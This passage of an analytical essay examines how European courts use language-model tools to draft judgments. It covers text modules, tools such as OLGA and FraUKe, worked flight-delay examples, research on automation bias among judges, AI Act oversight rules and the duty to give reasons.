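| Modules chosen by facts | Extracts facts from the pleadings and assembles paragraphs that judges wrote earlier | Mass claims under settled case law | A misread fact brings in the wrong paragraph |
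| Generated passage | Writes one part, such as the reasons on a single issue, from the file or the judge's notes | Ordinary law applied to unusual facts | An invented or distorted statement |
| Complete draft | Writes the whole judgment and so proposes a result | Highly standardised claims | A convincing judgment with the wrong result |

Courts can use templates without a language model. The Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte list several rule-based programs that work this way. One in Schleswig-Holstein calculates how the parties share the costs and words the order accordingly. Another, in Hamburg, combines a creditor's draft attachment order with the list of debts and adds the case number. These programs always give the same output for the same input, so a clerk can check the result by hand. But when Hesse studied whether software robots could take over frequently repeated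 steps, it found only marginal gains, and it has no plans for a wider rollout.

A text module is a paragraph that a judge has written in advance for a recurring question. Judges handling mass claims have long copied such paragraphs from one judgment to the next. To draft with modules, a language model only has to find the facts that determine which ones apply. Correcting a module improves every later draft that uses it, but an unnoticed mistake is repeated in all of them.

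Generated text is useful where no text module exists, because nobody can write paragraphs in advance for every set of facts. But the judge has to check each generated passage in full, since nobody has read it before.

The court presidents want courts to prefer rule-based software and keep language models to a minimum. If a tool needs both, they suggest splitting the task so that the model handles only what rules cannot. They also recommend a low "temperature", the setting that controls how often the program picks less probable words. This makes the output more uniform but doesn't ensure that it is true. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, a low temperature makes it give that answer more consistently.

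### OLGA, FraUKe and the Erding pilot

The best-known German tools work mainly with extracted facts and text modules. OLGA supports the higher regional courts in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe with diesel cases, in which car buyers claim that a manufacturer manipulated emissions. *KI Grundlagenpapier 2026* (2026), the full version of the court presidents' paper, describes how OLGA helps judges review claims faster, sort them into categories and extract relevant information from documents. A judge can then group all the appeals about one engine, decide the common legal question and adapt a single text to each case. She chooses the outcome, and the reasons come from her own text modules.

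A wrong figure can still do a lot of damage. When a buyer returns a manipulated car, German courts usually deduct something for the use he has had from it:

deduction = purchase price × kilometres driven ÷ kilometres the car could still be expected to run when he bought it

Suppose a buyer paid €30,000 for a car, drove it 100,000 km, and could have expected it to last 250,000 km. The deduction is €12,000, so he receives €18,000. If the tool reads the mileage as 10,000 km, the deduction falls to €1,200 and he receives €28,800. The arithmetic is correct in both cases and the reasons read equally well, so the judge can find the mistake only by checking the source page.

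FraUKe, short for "Frankfurt electronic judgment configurator", went further by analysing the statement of claim and the defence in a flight-delay case, checking the relevant facts, and producing a proposed judgment. The Frankfurt local court and IBM completed it in 2022 as a demonstrator, a working model meant to show that an idea is feasible. The presidents include it among the tools that can help prepare drafts from text modules.

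It is less clear whether the judge or FraUKe chose the outcome. The presidents call FraUKe's output an "automatisierten Urteilsvorschlag" (automated proposal for a judgment), which suggests that FraUKe did. Elsewhere they say only that it helped judges process cases and word their judgments, and a judge could have decided the case before using that help. Anyone who wants to copy FraUKe would need to clarify this first, because reviewing a proposed outcome is very different work from deciding the case and then getting help with the wording.

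OLGA is in live use at both courts, while the FraUKe project has ended. Hesse now plans to test MAKI in mass claims. The presidents report no measurements for OLGA or FraUKe.

In a third project, Bavaria is working with the company Ocos Solutions to pilot a tool at the local court in Erding, near Munich airport. The tool extracts data from the claim and drafts a judgment for selected types of flight case. The courts in Nuremberg and Memmingen may follow. The presidents mention extraction only from the claim, whereas FraUKe also analysed the defence. If the Erding tool works from the claim alone, its draft can reflect only the passenger's side. That is enough when the airline does not respond, but in a contested case the judge has to work the defence into the draft herself.

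The one figure in circulation for time saved comes from IBM, a vendor that helped to build both OLGA and FraUKe. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of how courts in Brazil, China and the United States use AI, cites IBM for the claim that some systems can cut case processing time by over 50%. It doesn't specify which system achieved this, in how many cases, or whether "processing time" means a judge's working hours or the months a party waits.

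A tool that only helps with drafting is unlikely to save that much time. According to the presidents, working through the file usually takes longer than writing the decision. Suppose a case takes two hours to read and one to write. Halving the writing time would save thirty minutes, a sixth of the total, and eliminating it would save only a third. To save more than half, the tool would also have to shorten the reading, and if it omits a defence, that can change the result.

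### A flight-delay claim from pleading to draft

EU Regulation 261/2004 makes flight delays a good test for modules because it fixes the compensation in advance. Passengers receive €250 for flights of up to 1,500 km, €400 for longer flights within the EU and other flights of up to 3,500 km, and €600 for all remaining flights. The airline may halve the €600 if the delay is under four hours. The text of the regulation grants these sums for cancelled flights and denied boarding. In 2009 the EU Court of Justice extended them to passengers who arrive at least three hours late. EU legislators have been negotiating new rules, so a tool has to use the thresholds and amounts that applied on the day of the flight.

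Suppose a passenger flew from Frankfurt to Lisbon, about 1,900 km, on 10 March 2025. She should have arrived at 14:00 but arrived at 17:40, and she sues for €400. A tool based on modules could proceed like this:

1. **Extraction.** A language model finds the flight number, the date, the booking, the airports and both arrival times, and links each to a page.
2. **Comparison.** It checks the defence for each of these facts. The airline admits the booking and the delay.
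3. **Calculation.** An ordinary program computes 220 minutes of delay, which is above the limit of 180, and selects €400 for the distance.
4. **Selection.** The program picks the modules on the passenger's right to compensation, the distance and the interest.
5. **Assembly.** It fills in the facts and adds the operative part, which orders the airline to pay €400 plus interest and to bear the costs.

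The judge checks the extracted facts against the file, reads the draft and signs it if she agrees. This process does not require generated reasons, and having a model rephrase the paragraph on distance for every passenger would only add opportunities for error.

The tool can still extract the wrong arrival time. The Court of Justice has held that a flight arrives when at least one of the aircraft's doors opens. If the plane had touched down at 16:55 and the door had opened at 17:02, the delay would have been 182 minutes and the passenger would have won. A tool that used the touchdown time would calculate 175 minutes and select the module for dismissing the claim. The field in the program should therefore be labelled "door opened", not "landed", and the tool should flag any delay close to the limit.

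Now suppose the airline defends itself. It need not pay if it proves that the delay resulted from extraordinary circumstances that it could not have avoided even by taking all reasonable measures. Some versions of this defence are as routine as the claim:

- The airline writes "extraordinary circumstances" and gives no details. A module can explain that it bears the burden of proof and has alleged nothing that the court could examine.
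- The airline reports a fault that it discovered during ordinary maintenance. The Court of Justice decided in 2008 that such faults are generally part of running an airline, so a module can deal with this too.

A collision with a bird, by contrast, is an extraordinary circumstance, as the Court of Justice held in 2017. It also held that courts must deduct only the part of the delay that such a circumstance caused, and only if the airline took all reasonable measures to limit the consequences. The airline still owes compensation if the remaining delay is three hours or more.

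In the Lisbon case, suppose the inspection after the collision took 30 minutes. By then the crew had reached their legal limit on working hours, and the airline needed another 190 minutes to bring in a new crew. The airline argues that the bird caused both delays. The passenger replies that an airline with dozens of flights a day from Frankfurt should keep a crew on standby.

If the judge agrees with the airline, she deducts all 220 minutes and dismisses the claim. If she agrees with the passenger, she deducts 30 minutes, 190 remain, and the airline pays €400. A program can do the subtraction, but first someone has to decide what a reasonable airline would have done that day, perhaps after hearing a witness from its operations centre. A tool that found "bird strike" in the defence and selected the module on birds would have drafted a dismissal without anyone deciding this.

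A rule map can help a tool stop at the right point. It turns a provision into a diagram of questions, each leading to the next or to a result. For this claim, the questions might be whether the regulation covers the flight, whether the delay reached three hours, what caused it, and what the airline could have done about it. If a language model answers each question from the file and a program follows the diagram, the judge can see where the result came from. The court presidents see considerable potential in this combination.

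However, the diagram does not make the answers reliable. A model has to assess the evidence to answer "Could the airline have avoided the wait for a crew?", even though the diagram presents this as a yes-or-no question. A well-designed diagram would mark such questions for the judge and leave the answers blank.

The presidents suggest using drafting tools in other mass claims, such as those over online gambling, sports betting and data breaches at technology companies. Similar limits will apply. In the data breach cases, judges can use a module to explain why the company broke the law, since the reasons are the same for every user, but whether the leak harmed a particular user, and how much, depends on what happened to her.

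### Fuller drafting in Brazil and China

Other civil law systems have accepted generated text more quickly. Brazil has one of the highest litigation rates in the world, and its courts are building their own generative tools for core judicial work, according to Ferrari and colleagues. Ferrari, a federal judge in Brazil, belonged to the working group that prepared national rules on generative AI. She and her colleagues attribute the rapid adoption to strong central leadership and a common commitment to digital records. Both are harder to achieve in Germany, where the states run most of the courts and have developed several tools in parallel.

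Brazil's highest court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal, introduced a tool called MARIA in December 2024. It drafts headnotes, reports on certain appeals and first analyses of one type of complaint. This is mostly drafting at the third level, since the tool produces parts of a decision that a judge's office then uses. A 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice sorts uses of AI by risk, much like the EU AI Act. It forbids some, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend, and requires safeguards for others.

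China goes further, with a national system that finds and analyses similar cases and drafts judgments, regional "robojudges", and a national foundation model for the judiciary, according to Ferrari and colleagues. They link this to the volume of cases, pressure for standardisation, and the government's ambitions for AI and for the standing of the courts. The risk of imitation is acute when a system drafts from similar cases, because the choice of cases largely determines the proposed result. If the system compares the Lisbon claim with ten bird-strike cases that airlines won, its draft will probably dismiss the claim, even if all of those airlines had a crew on standby.

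In June 2024, the Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen launched a language model system that supports judges through 85 steps, by the court's own count, from the filing of a case to the written judgment. That count reflects how widely the court has built the system into its work, but it doesn't measure how often judges correct drafts or how often a wrong draft goes uncorrected. To learn from Brazil or China, a European ministry would need to know what share of drafts judges changed, what kinds of changes they made, and how the judgments fared on appeal. A high volume of drafts would not be enough, since judges can produce drafts quickly and still spend hours correcting them.

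CEPEJ lists one European tool with a similar approach, the Bulgarian model that drafts from binding and selected case law. Users describe their issue and receive a suitable template or text. CEPEJ classifies the tool under the prediction of litigation outcomes, which makes sense because it needs a result before it can write the reasons.

### What benchmarks of judgment writing measure

JuDGE, a Chinese benchmark from 2025, tests the fourth level directly. The model receives the facts of a criminal case and has to write the complete judgment. Software then compares the offence, sentence, cited provisions and wording with those in the court's actual judgment. The researchers tried giving models a few examples, training them further, and letting them search a collection of statutes and earlier judgments. Searching helped, but they still saw substantial room for improvement.

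Scoring the sentence imposed and the provisions cited is useful because a mistake in either is hard to excuse. Similarity of wording is as weak a measure here as for summaries, since a better-reasoned judgment that was worded differently would score badly. The benchmark also treats the real judgment as correct, although some judgments are wrong.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and the strongest did well on the German exam cases in BenGER. But both tests supply the facts, so good results support using a model to write up facts a judge has already found. Those results are much weaker evidence for giving a model the bird strike file and asking it for a judgment.

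### Fixing the outcome before or after the draft

Courts that want generated reasons can ask the model for a full proposal or have it write up what the judge has already decided. In *KI Grundlagenpapier 2026*, the court presidents describe a more restrictive option in which the judge first outlines her legal reasoning and uses the tool only as a "Schreibhilfe" (writing aid).

The quality of that outline matters a great deal. If the judge in the sheep case types only "claim succeeds", the model has to come up with the reasons, and it might write that the hole in the fence was too small for a sheep. Nobody measured the hole. A better outline has one line for each condition:

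- *Fault:* he left the gate open despite the sign, as the neighbour testified.
- *Damage:* two sheep, €600, as the invoice shows.
- *Causal link:* the tracks lead from the gate to the canal.

This takes a few minutes, and the judge can then compare the draft with her notes. Any reason that isn't in her notes came from the model, and she can delete it or check it against the file. With a full proposal, she has nothing of her own to compare it with.

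The full proposal, however, can contain something the judge has missed. In the case of the builder who sued for €18,000 after the time limit had expired, a judge who overlooks the customer's one sentence about the time limit will decide for the builder, and a writing aid will produce two pages of good reasons for that decision. A model that worked through the whole file might have proposed dismissing the claim. A proposal can also save more time, and in mass claims it may help judges treat passengers from the same flight alike. The presidents expect such tools to prevent mistakes that judges make when they adapt an old judgment to a new case.

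A court can get much of this benefit without a proposal. The presidents suggest that a tool could check the judge's own text for contradictions and errors of reasoning, generate critical questions, and check whether the result agrees with the case law of the highest courts. In the builder's case, one question could be how the judge intends to deal with the sentence on page 31 about the time limit. The best time for these objections is after she has written her outline and before the model drafts anything, when changing her mind means rewriting three lines instead of ten pages. The tool must have access to the file, because from her outline alone it can find a contradiction but not a forgotten defence.

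When a tool proposes a complete judgment, the presidents want the text to be unmistakably a suggestion. They also recommend that the tool point out differing legal opinions or act as a devil's advocate against its own draft. This is better than a bare proposal, but the objections come from the same model and may miss the same things. If the model overlooked the time limit when drafting, it may well overlook it again when criticising the draft.

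The presidents are not entirely consistent about how far such tools may go. In the chapter on possible uses, they accept that the tools may propose entire decisions in mass claims where needed. In their overall assessment, they say that humans must make evaluative decisions and write the reasons for them, and they allow language models preparatory tasks at most. The two positions are compatible if a proposed decision in a mass claim contains no evaluation, a condition met by the undisputed Lisbon case but not by the case involving the bird. In a 2022 resolution, *Beschluss der 74. Jahrestagung zum Einsatz kuenstlicher Intelligenz KI und algorithmischer Systeme*, the presidents had already called for greater transparency from software that proposes decisions.

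This also suggests how to choose between the two orders. Where the case law is settled and the judge has confirmed the facts, the result follows from a calculation, and requiring her to state it before the tool drafts the reasons adds little. Where the result depends on conflicting evidence or an open standard such as "reasonable measures", she should decide before the tool drafts any text. The tool remains high-risk under the AI Act in both cases.

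A single tool can handle both kinds of case. For a claim without a real defence, it assembles the modules and presents the draft. When the defence mentions a bird strike, it displays the passages on the crew, asks the judge how many of the 220 minutes she attributes to the bird and why, and writes nothing until she answers.

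## Keeping the judge's review real: automation bias

When a tool presents a finished draft, the judge has to catch its mistakes. Psychologists studied this kind of checking in cockpits and hospitals long before courts had language models. They found that automation bias, the habit of relying on a system's output instead of checking it, leads to two kinds of error.

An error of commission means following a wrong output despite having information that contradicts it. In the flight-delay case, the tool stops counting at touchdown. The judge may have seen the page showing that the door opened later, but she assumes the tool counted correctly and signs the dismissal. An error of omission means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In the case of the builder who sued too late, the draft doesn't mention the time limit, so the judge never looks for it.

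The presidents of the Oberlandesgerichte (higher regional courts) attribute the default effect to anchoring. A ready-made text becomes the starting point, and departing from it feels like effort even when the change would be easy. Suppose a judge would have awarded an injured cyclist €9,000 on her own, but the draft awards €6,000. She finds that too low and raises it to €7,000, which is still €2,000 less than she would have awarded without the draft.

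The presidents warn that automation bias becomes more likely when people routinely make many similar decisions, as in mass claims. If 95% of the drafts in flight-delay cases are right, a judge who checks each one thoroughly finds nothing wrong in nineteen out of twenty. The files also look alike, and the difference that matters may be one digit in a mileage figure.

### Studies with working judges

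The largest experiment took place in Pakistan, a common law country. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups. One group of 1,197 received a chatbot that searches Pakistani statutes and judgments, and training in using it for judicial work. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the course.

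Training greatly affected how much judges used the chatbot. Judges who took the tailored course sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who took the general one. They also used it more for improving text and summarising, and less for open legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot. In about a fifth of all prompts, users asked the chatbot to do something close to judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from the judge.

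Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In districts where about a fifth of the judges had the chatbot and the tailored course, the increase was 6.3%, or 1,848 cases a year, and the rate of appeals did not rise. If the whole increase came from those judges, they resolved nearly a third more cases, which is a large effect to attribute to a chatbot. The estimate also covers only one year after the training began.

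None of this measures whether the judges caught the chatbot's mistakes. Appeals are a weak measure of that because many people who wrongly lose a small claim will not pay to challenge the judgment, and Mehmood and colleagues do not yet know how many appeals succeeded. They also had a language model compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later one higher in about 59% of comparisons for the trained group and 42% for the group without the chatbot, but a well-written judgment can still overlook a defence.

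Most other evidence on real judges comes from American criminal courts, where software scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine*. In the first randomised trial in a working court, with a sample of 1,891, judges who received a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their rate of wrong predictions about reoffending did not differ significantly from that of judges without scores. In Virginia, such scores influenced sentences less over time, although one might expect judges to become less critical of a familiar tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance.

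However, the scores do affect some decisions. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports on an analysis of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, which found that judges using the scores imposed markedly less jail time but appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

Judges who often override a tool are not necessarily reviewing its output well. In one study covered by the review, some of the 62 judges made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, while others made worse ones. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. A court that counts only how often judges reject drafts would miss the difference between the two groups.

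*Algorithms and Legal Decisions* (2025), a trial registration, describes a planned experiment with all public prosecutors in the Czech Republic, a civil law country. It is designed to test how risk scores affect the sentences prosecutors recommend in two hypothetical theft cases, and whether it matters who else knows the score. The second question is also relevant to judges, who may hesitate to depart from a draft if a superior or a court of appeal can see it.

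### Law students reviewing undefended claims

The experiment most similar to checking a court's draft used students as participants. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built a tool for the Superior Court of Los Angeles. The court handles as many as 30,000 debt collection cases a year in which the creditor asks for judgment because the debtor has not responded. Someone still has to check that the creditor has met the legal requirements, much as a judge must check a flight-delay claim when the airline does not respond.

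For each requirement, the tool answers "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links its explanation to passages in the file. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then gave each of them twelve real cases and up to ten minutes per case. Half the reviews were done with the tool and half without. On average, the tool raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by about a quarter. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the seven requirements:

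| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone got right. The correct recommendations still helped them more than the wrong ones hurt. Even with the tool, students missed half of the six cases in which the creditor had not properly proved who owned the debt, as did students working alone.

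These results are encouraging, especially since the tool used GPT-4.1, which is far behind today's models. But the students knew they were in a study, and they had more than twice as long per case as court staff, who spend four minutes.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's view

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it helps people to form their own view before seeing an AI's. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They were also shown the view of a fictitious AI system, which contradicted the statements in the last case. Half the participants saw the AI's view before giving their own, and the other half saw it afterwards.

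| Correct answers | AI's view first | Own view first |
|---|---|---|
| Own view in the case where the AI was wrong | 37% | 66% |
| Response when asked to confirm or change the wrong AI view | 34% | 43% |
| Own view in both cases where the AI was right | 63% | 35% |

When the AI was wrong, people who judged first were far more accurate than those who saw its view first, but they lost most of this advantage once they saw its view. The remaining difference, 43% against 34%, could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave similar results when the AI was wrong. People who judged first again gave better initial answers, but after seeing the AI's view only 31% were right in all three such cases, against 30% of those who saw it first. This experiment did not confirm the benefit of seeing a correct AI view first.

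In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people fully accepted the AI's wrong view, and 58 gave the right answer. The remaining 67 must therefore have chosen "medium", although the statements pointed clearly in one direction. They had noticed that something was wrong but still moved towards the AI's answer, like the judge who raised the cyclist's award by too little.

Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that assesses the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. They cite a report that officials disagree with its assessments only 3.2% of the time, and that only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. The first figure covers all assessments and the second covers only high-risk ones, so they do not by themselves show extreme automation bias. If the system correctly assesses most prisoners as low-risk, officials should agree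 with it most of the time.

The procedure may also discourage officials from disagreeing with the tool. An official can confirm RisCanvi's assessment without anyone else's approval, but a second person has to approve any change. A court that required a colleague's approval before a judge could reject a draft would give judges the same incentive to accept it, and would undermine the rules against forcing judges to use such tools.

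### How far these results apply to draft judgments

Judges might be more careful than students or volunteers because they know the law better, have to justify their decisions and face appeals. But they also have hundreds of pending cases, whereas the participants in these experiments had three, nine or twelve. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier research in which laypeople and professionals reacted similarly to risk scores, but reading a judgment requires more expertise than reading a score.

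The difference between a score and a draft matters more. A judge can compare a single score with her own impression, but a ten-page draft contains dozens of claims, and its most serious error may be an omission. The studies of risk scores mainly test whether people follow a wrong recommendation and provide little evidence about whether they notice a missing defence. The finding that American judges often override scores is therefore weak evidence that European judges will correct drafts.

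A judge who receives a score still has to write her own decision, so rejecting the score adds almost no work. If she rejects a draft, she may have to replace pages of text. This could make the default effect stronger than in the experiments, though persuasive text that cites the file might also be easier to check than a bare number.

The AI in Agudo's experiments was wrong in a third of the cases, and a court is unlikely to adopt a tool with that error rate. So the participants had more reason to stay alert than a judge who has just read fifty correct drafts in a row.

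### How a better model can lose part of its benefit

A simple calculation shows why this matters:

wrong judgments = drafts × share of drafts that are wrong × share of errors the judge misses

Suppose judges receive 1,000 drafts, 5% of them wrong, and catch 60% of the errors. They correct 30 of the 50 wrong drafts and sign the other 20. The court then installs a better model that gets only 2% of drafts wrong. Because errors have become rare, the judges check less carefully and catch only 30% of them.

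| | Wrong drafts | Errors caught | Wrong judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 |
| Better model, same care | 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 |
| Better model, less care | 20 | 6 (30%) | 14 |
| Better model, no checking | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The new model produces 60% fewer wrong drafts, but the number of wrong judgments falls by only 30%. If the judges had checked as carefully as before, the court would have avoided twelve wrong judgments instead of six. If they stopped checking altogether, they would sign as many wrong judgments as they did with the old model. If they checked as they do now but the new model got 3% of drafts wrong instead of 2%, they would sign 21 wrong judgments, one more than with the old model.

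These numbers are illustrative, and none of the experiments above measured how vigilance changes as a model improves. The calculation also leaves out correct drafts that judges wrongly change. If they did this to 1% of the new model's 980 correct drafts, they would add about ten wrong judgments. A court should therefore measure both kinds of mistake, and do so again whenever it changes the model.

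### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

The experiments support having the judge write down her view before she sees the draft, although the draft can still change her mind. She should keep her notes beside the draft and check the file again before she changes her result. Otherwise she may settle on a compromise that nothing in the file supports, such as awarding the builder half of his €18,000 claim because the draft dismissed it.

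Agudo and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that the human decides and the AI checks the decision for mistakes. They want a third person or a committee to settle any disagreement. On a panel of judges, the other members can do this. A judge sitting alone can ask a colleague for advice, but in Germany the right to the lawful judge prevents the colleague from making the final decision.

A tool could write one draft that allows the claim and another that dismisses it, so that neither becomes the default. It would then have to search for reasons on both sides. In the builder's case, a model looking for grounds to dismiss the claim would be more likely to find the sentence about the time limit. However, the judge would have twice as much to read, and a well-written draft might make a weak case look stronger than it is. The experiments above did not test this idea.

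**Planted errors.** Airport scanners sometimes show security staff images of fictitious weapons to keep them alert. A court could similarly add drafts with known errors to a judge's work and tell her afterwards what she missed. This would also supply the catch rate for the calculation above. The experiments did not test whether planted errors keep judges alert. A planted error in a live case could end up in a signed judgment, so it is safer to use copies of closed cases. Only the judge should see her individual results, since a superior could use them in her appraisal.

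Research supports tools that take the judge to the right page over tools that give her a text to read instead. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations of an AI's reasoning made people rely more on its wrong answers, while explanations that helped them check the evidence reduced over-reliance. They also describe an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

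A checklist can help judges notice omissions, which links cannot reveal. The Los Angeles tool had to answer every question on a fixed list, including whether the claim was brought in time. If the builder's tool had a line reading "Time limit: no objection found", the judge would at least know what to look for. The checklist may help even without AI, since students who had it but not the tool rejected more defective cases than the court had.

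A judge who has one minute for a draft cannot check it against a forty-page file, however alert she is. Worledge and colleagues gave everyone the same time limit, so their experiment does not show how much accuracy depends on time. A court could time careful reviews of a sample of drafts to learn how long they take. If each takes twelve minutes, reviewing 200 drafts a month takes 40 hours, and the staffing formula has to include those hours.

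The Pakistani training course had six 90-minute sessions over three weeks, with practical assignments and a final project. Judges learned about invented citations and practised checking answers against the sources. The experiment provides good evidence that such training changes which tasks judges give to a tool, but it didn't test whether they catch more errors. A European court could test this by giving judges the same set of flawed drafts before the course, after it, and again six months later.

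### Article 14 of the AI Act

From 2 December 2027, article 14 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system or decide not to use it. Finally, they must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

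The provider builds some of these safeguards into the tool and specifies others for the court to put in place. Under article 26, the court must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support they need. A judge already has the authority, so in practice the court has to worry more about training and time.

A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a notice on every draft that the text may contain errors, but this would probably do little. A sceptical judge already knows that drafts may contain errors, and the default effect can influence her anyway. In Agudo's first experiment, five out of six participants rejected the AI's wrong view, but more than half of them still failed to give the right answer.

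Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a court has good reason to ask for more than a warning. It can require the provider to let judges enter their own view before a draft appears, to place links beside each factual statement, and to make rejecting a draft as easy as accepting it. The court can then test whether judges using the tool find errors.

### The comparison with judges who work without AI

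Defenders of these tools object that judges make mistakes and anchor on irrelevant numbers even without AI. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges estimated the damages for a serious injury. Those asked only for an amount gave an average of $1,249,000. Others first had to rule on whether the claim reached the $75,000 minimum for a federal court, a figure unrelated to the severity of the injury. They gave an average of $882,000, or 29% less.

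Judges also simplify. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, American federal courts say they weigh up to thirteen factors when they decide whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but their decisions appear to depend on only two of those factors. A tool that applies all thirteen might improve these decisions, even if the judge follows it rather uncritically.

In some experiments, language models have been more consistent than judges or have followed the law more closely. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that models and 123 retired judges gave in two fictional criminal cases. The models' sentences varied much less, though consistent sentences can still be wrong. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated earlier experiments with human judges and found that a language model applied precedent more accurately than the judges had. The model applied the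 law strictly, much like students who had taken the same test. Whether this makes it a better judge depends partly on how much freedom the law should leave for fairness in individual cases.

The most persuasive evidence for the objection comes from Los Angeles, because it concerns real judgments. Worledge and colleagues checked 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment without AI. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections to the creditor's documents before judgment. In a random sample of just over 90 requests, the court rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment.

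The objection is right about the comparison. If judges working without a tool get 30 out of 1,000 cases wrong, even careless use of the better model in the calculation above would help the parties, because it leaves only 14 wrong judgments. If judges without a tool get only 10 wrong, careless use of the model would harm the parties.

Few courts know their own error rate. The researchers measured it in Los Angeles by having three trained assistants independently review each file, at an average of 14 minutes per review. A European court could review a few hundred old flight-delay judgments in the same way before its judges see their first draft from a language model.

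## Giving reasons, disclosing AI use and correcting errors

When the judge misses a mistake, the parties are the next people who can catch it. They never see the draft or the tool, so they have to find the mistake in the judgment, mainly in its reasons.

### What the duty to give reasons requires

The losing party reads the reasons to learn why she lost and to decide whether an appeal is worth the money. The court of appeal reads them to check whether the result follows from the facts and the law. The duty to give reasons also disciplines the judge, because she has to explain her result to people who wanted a different one.

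Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights derives the duty to give them from the right to a fair hearing. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a landlord sued to evict a tenant, who argued among other things that the claim was brought too late. The tenant won at first instance, but the appeal court ordered the eviction without mentioning the time limit. The European Court found a violation because nobody could tell whether the appeal court had overlooked the argument or had meant to reject it, and if so, why. It did not decide whether the argument was sound. The builder's customer would have the same complaint, because the summary left out the customer's one sentence about the time limit.

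Under *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999), a court need not answer every argument in detail, and an appeal court may in principle adopt the reasons of the court below. But *Helle v. Finland* (1997) requires a court that adopts them to have actually addressed the essential issues. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), a jury had convicted a man of murder without giving reasons. The Court accepted that lay juries need not give reasons, but it required enough safeguards for the accused to understand the verdict. The questions put to this jury were too vague to provide that understanding.

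National law contains similar duties:

- **Germany:** under section 313 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the reasons briefly summarise the considerations of fact and law on which the decision rests. Section 286 adds that the court must state what convinced it that a fact was true or untrue.
- **France:** article 455 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires the judgment to set out the parties' claims and arguments succinctly and to give reasons. Article 458 makes a judgment without reasons void.
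- **Italy:** article 111 of the constitution requires reasons for all judicial decisions.

In practice, the court must answer the decisive arguments, meaning those that would change the result if correct. A judgment on a flight-delay claim can ignore the passenger's complaint that the cabin crew were rude, but it must address the airline's argument that a bird strike caused the delay. Length is a poor sign of quality because a model can easily write a page on each of ten minor points and omit a decisive one. The judge should therefore list the decisive arguments herself and find the paragraph that answers each.

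### Fluent reasons for a result nobody reasoned towards

A language model can write reasons for either side. If the judge in the sheep case tells it that the farmer wins, it will explain that the tracks lead from the gate to the canal. If she tells it that the walker wins, it may explain that the tracks show only that sheep once passed that way, and that the hole was an obvious way out. Both texts would read well, so good writing no longer shows that anyone weighed the photographs.

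Critics call such reasons a facade. They argue that a judgment should record why the judge decided as she did, and that a text generated afterwards for a result nobody reasoned towards only looks like a judgment. The Spanish judges' bulletin by Montalbán Losada and colleagues describes the real challenge as preserving the "autoría intelectual" (intellectual authorship) of the decision.

The reply is that legal review has always covered the text a judge adopts, not its origin. Judges often sense the right result first and look for the reasons later, and nobody can inspect their thinking. A court of appeal asks whether the stated reasons justify the result. If they do, the losing party has received the reasons it is entitled to, whoever wrote them.

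Courts have faced a similar problem before, when judges copied one party's pleading into the judgment. In 2015 the joint chambers of Italy's Corte di cassazione held that copying does not make a judgment void if the reasons are clear, complete and attributable to the court. France's Cour de cassation has been stricter. It has quashed judgments that merely reproduced one side's arguments, because this "apparence de motivation" (appearance of reasoning) cast doubt on the court's impartiality. A drafting tool that works only from the statement of claim could produce much the same text as a judge who copied the claimant, even though the tool is not a party.

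The reply works well for reasoning that anyone can repeat, such as checking whether 182 minutes is more than three hours or whether article 1240 requires a fault, but badly for the assessment of witnesses. Suppose the model adds that the neighbour "testified calmly and without hesitation". The record of the hearing probably does not mention her tone, so the walker cannot disprove the sentence. A German appeal court is also bound by the first court's findings of fact unless specific indications raise doubts about them. An invented sentence like this could therefore protect a finding that nobody properly made. A judge should write the passages on why the court believed a witness herself, even if a tool drafts everything else.

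The reply also addresses only part of the purpose of giving reasons, because the duty is also meant to make the judge test her own view. The parties and the court of appeal can test a generated text, but they cannot tell from it whether she did this as she worked. If she did not, the court of appeal cannot make up for it afterwards.

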